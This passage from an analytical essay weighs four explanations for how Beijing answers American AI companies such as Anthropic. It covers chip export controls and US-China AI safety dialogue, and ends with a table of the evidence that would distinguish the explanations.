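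A third possibility is that Beijing watches Washington and mostly ignores what companies say. The commerce ministry's reply to the American agencies was long and specific and included a threat, while a spokesman answered Amodei in two sentences. The timing of the dialogue followed the two presidents' schedules. Chinese officials could also see that Washington does not always do what Anthropic wants. By May, according to TechCentral, the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips, against Anthropic's wishes.

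Beijing seems to pay attention to what American AI companies build and whom they exclude, and much less to what they propose. The commerce ministry complained about American companies that put broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms is a restriction of that kind. Before the dialogue, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", in which it accused the United States of trying to make China accept an order "partly defined by American companies", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. The accusation suggests that whoever wrote the post considers American companies influential.

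The remaining explanation is that Beijing answers different messages through different channels. Spokesmen and newspapers rebuke the race message, while vice premiers, retired ambassadors and professors remain open to cooperation. The events of September closely fit this explanation, as He Lifeng was discussing incident warnings with Bessent a few days after Guo's press conference and two days after the Global Times investigation. But any large government will produce a similar mixture without planning it. Trump's did, when the president rejected global regulation while his Treasury secretary was arranging talks. Showing that Beijing split its responses deliberately would require evidence that someone coordinated them.

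The weaker form of the third explanation fits the public record best. It explains the timing of the dialogue and the difference between the two ministries' replies, which the other three do not. It is also consistent with the silence after Altman's 2023 speech. I put little weight on this ranking, though, because the explanations overlap and a government that large could be doing all four things at once.

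### What would separate them

The decisive evidence would be internal, and most of it may stay secret for decades.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Beijing believes the race message | Private assessments that give American companies little chance of accepting limits |
| Beijing finds the race message useful | Instructions to editors to stress the chip demands, while private assessments take the safety appeals seriously |
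| Beijing watches Washington | Briefing papers for He Lifeng about Trump and the chip rules that barely mention company proposals |
| Beijing uses different channels | Orders that give the rebukes to spokesmen and the offers to negotiators or scholars |

Public statements cannot show which of the four explanations is right, because all four predict nearly the same statements. An official who believed that Amodei was a fraud would call his essay a Cold War playbook, and so would an official who privately agreed with half of it but wanted better terms on chips. Either could say so without committing Beijing to anything. Beijing also has to address several audiences at once. A spokesman who welcomed Amodei's appeal might seem to accept the controls that came with it, and would have to explain this to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

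Participants in private talks could narrow the possibilities sooner than the archives will. If Chinese negotiators asked their American counterparts about embedded evaluators, or how Anthropic would carry out a slowdown, they would be treating the companies' proposals as more than propaganda. The same would be true if they asked the question that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by Castillo and Chan, thinks Beijing is bound to ask: if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

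An American developer could also run its own test by repeating its call for joint limits while publicly dropping its request for tighter chip controls. If Chinese officials then responded to the offer, their earlier hostility was probably partly about the controls. If they said nothing, they might be waiting for Washington, or they might think the developer had changed only its wording.
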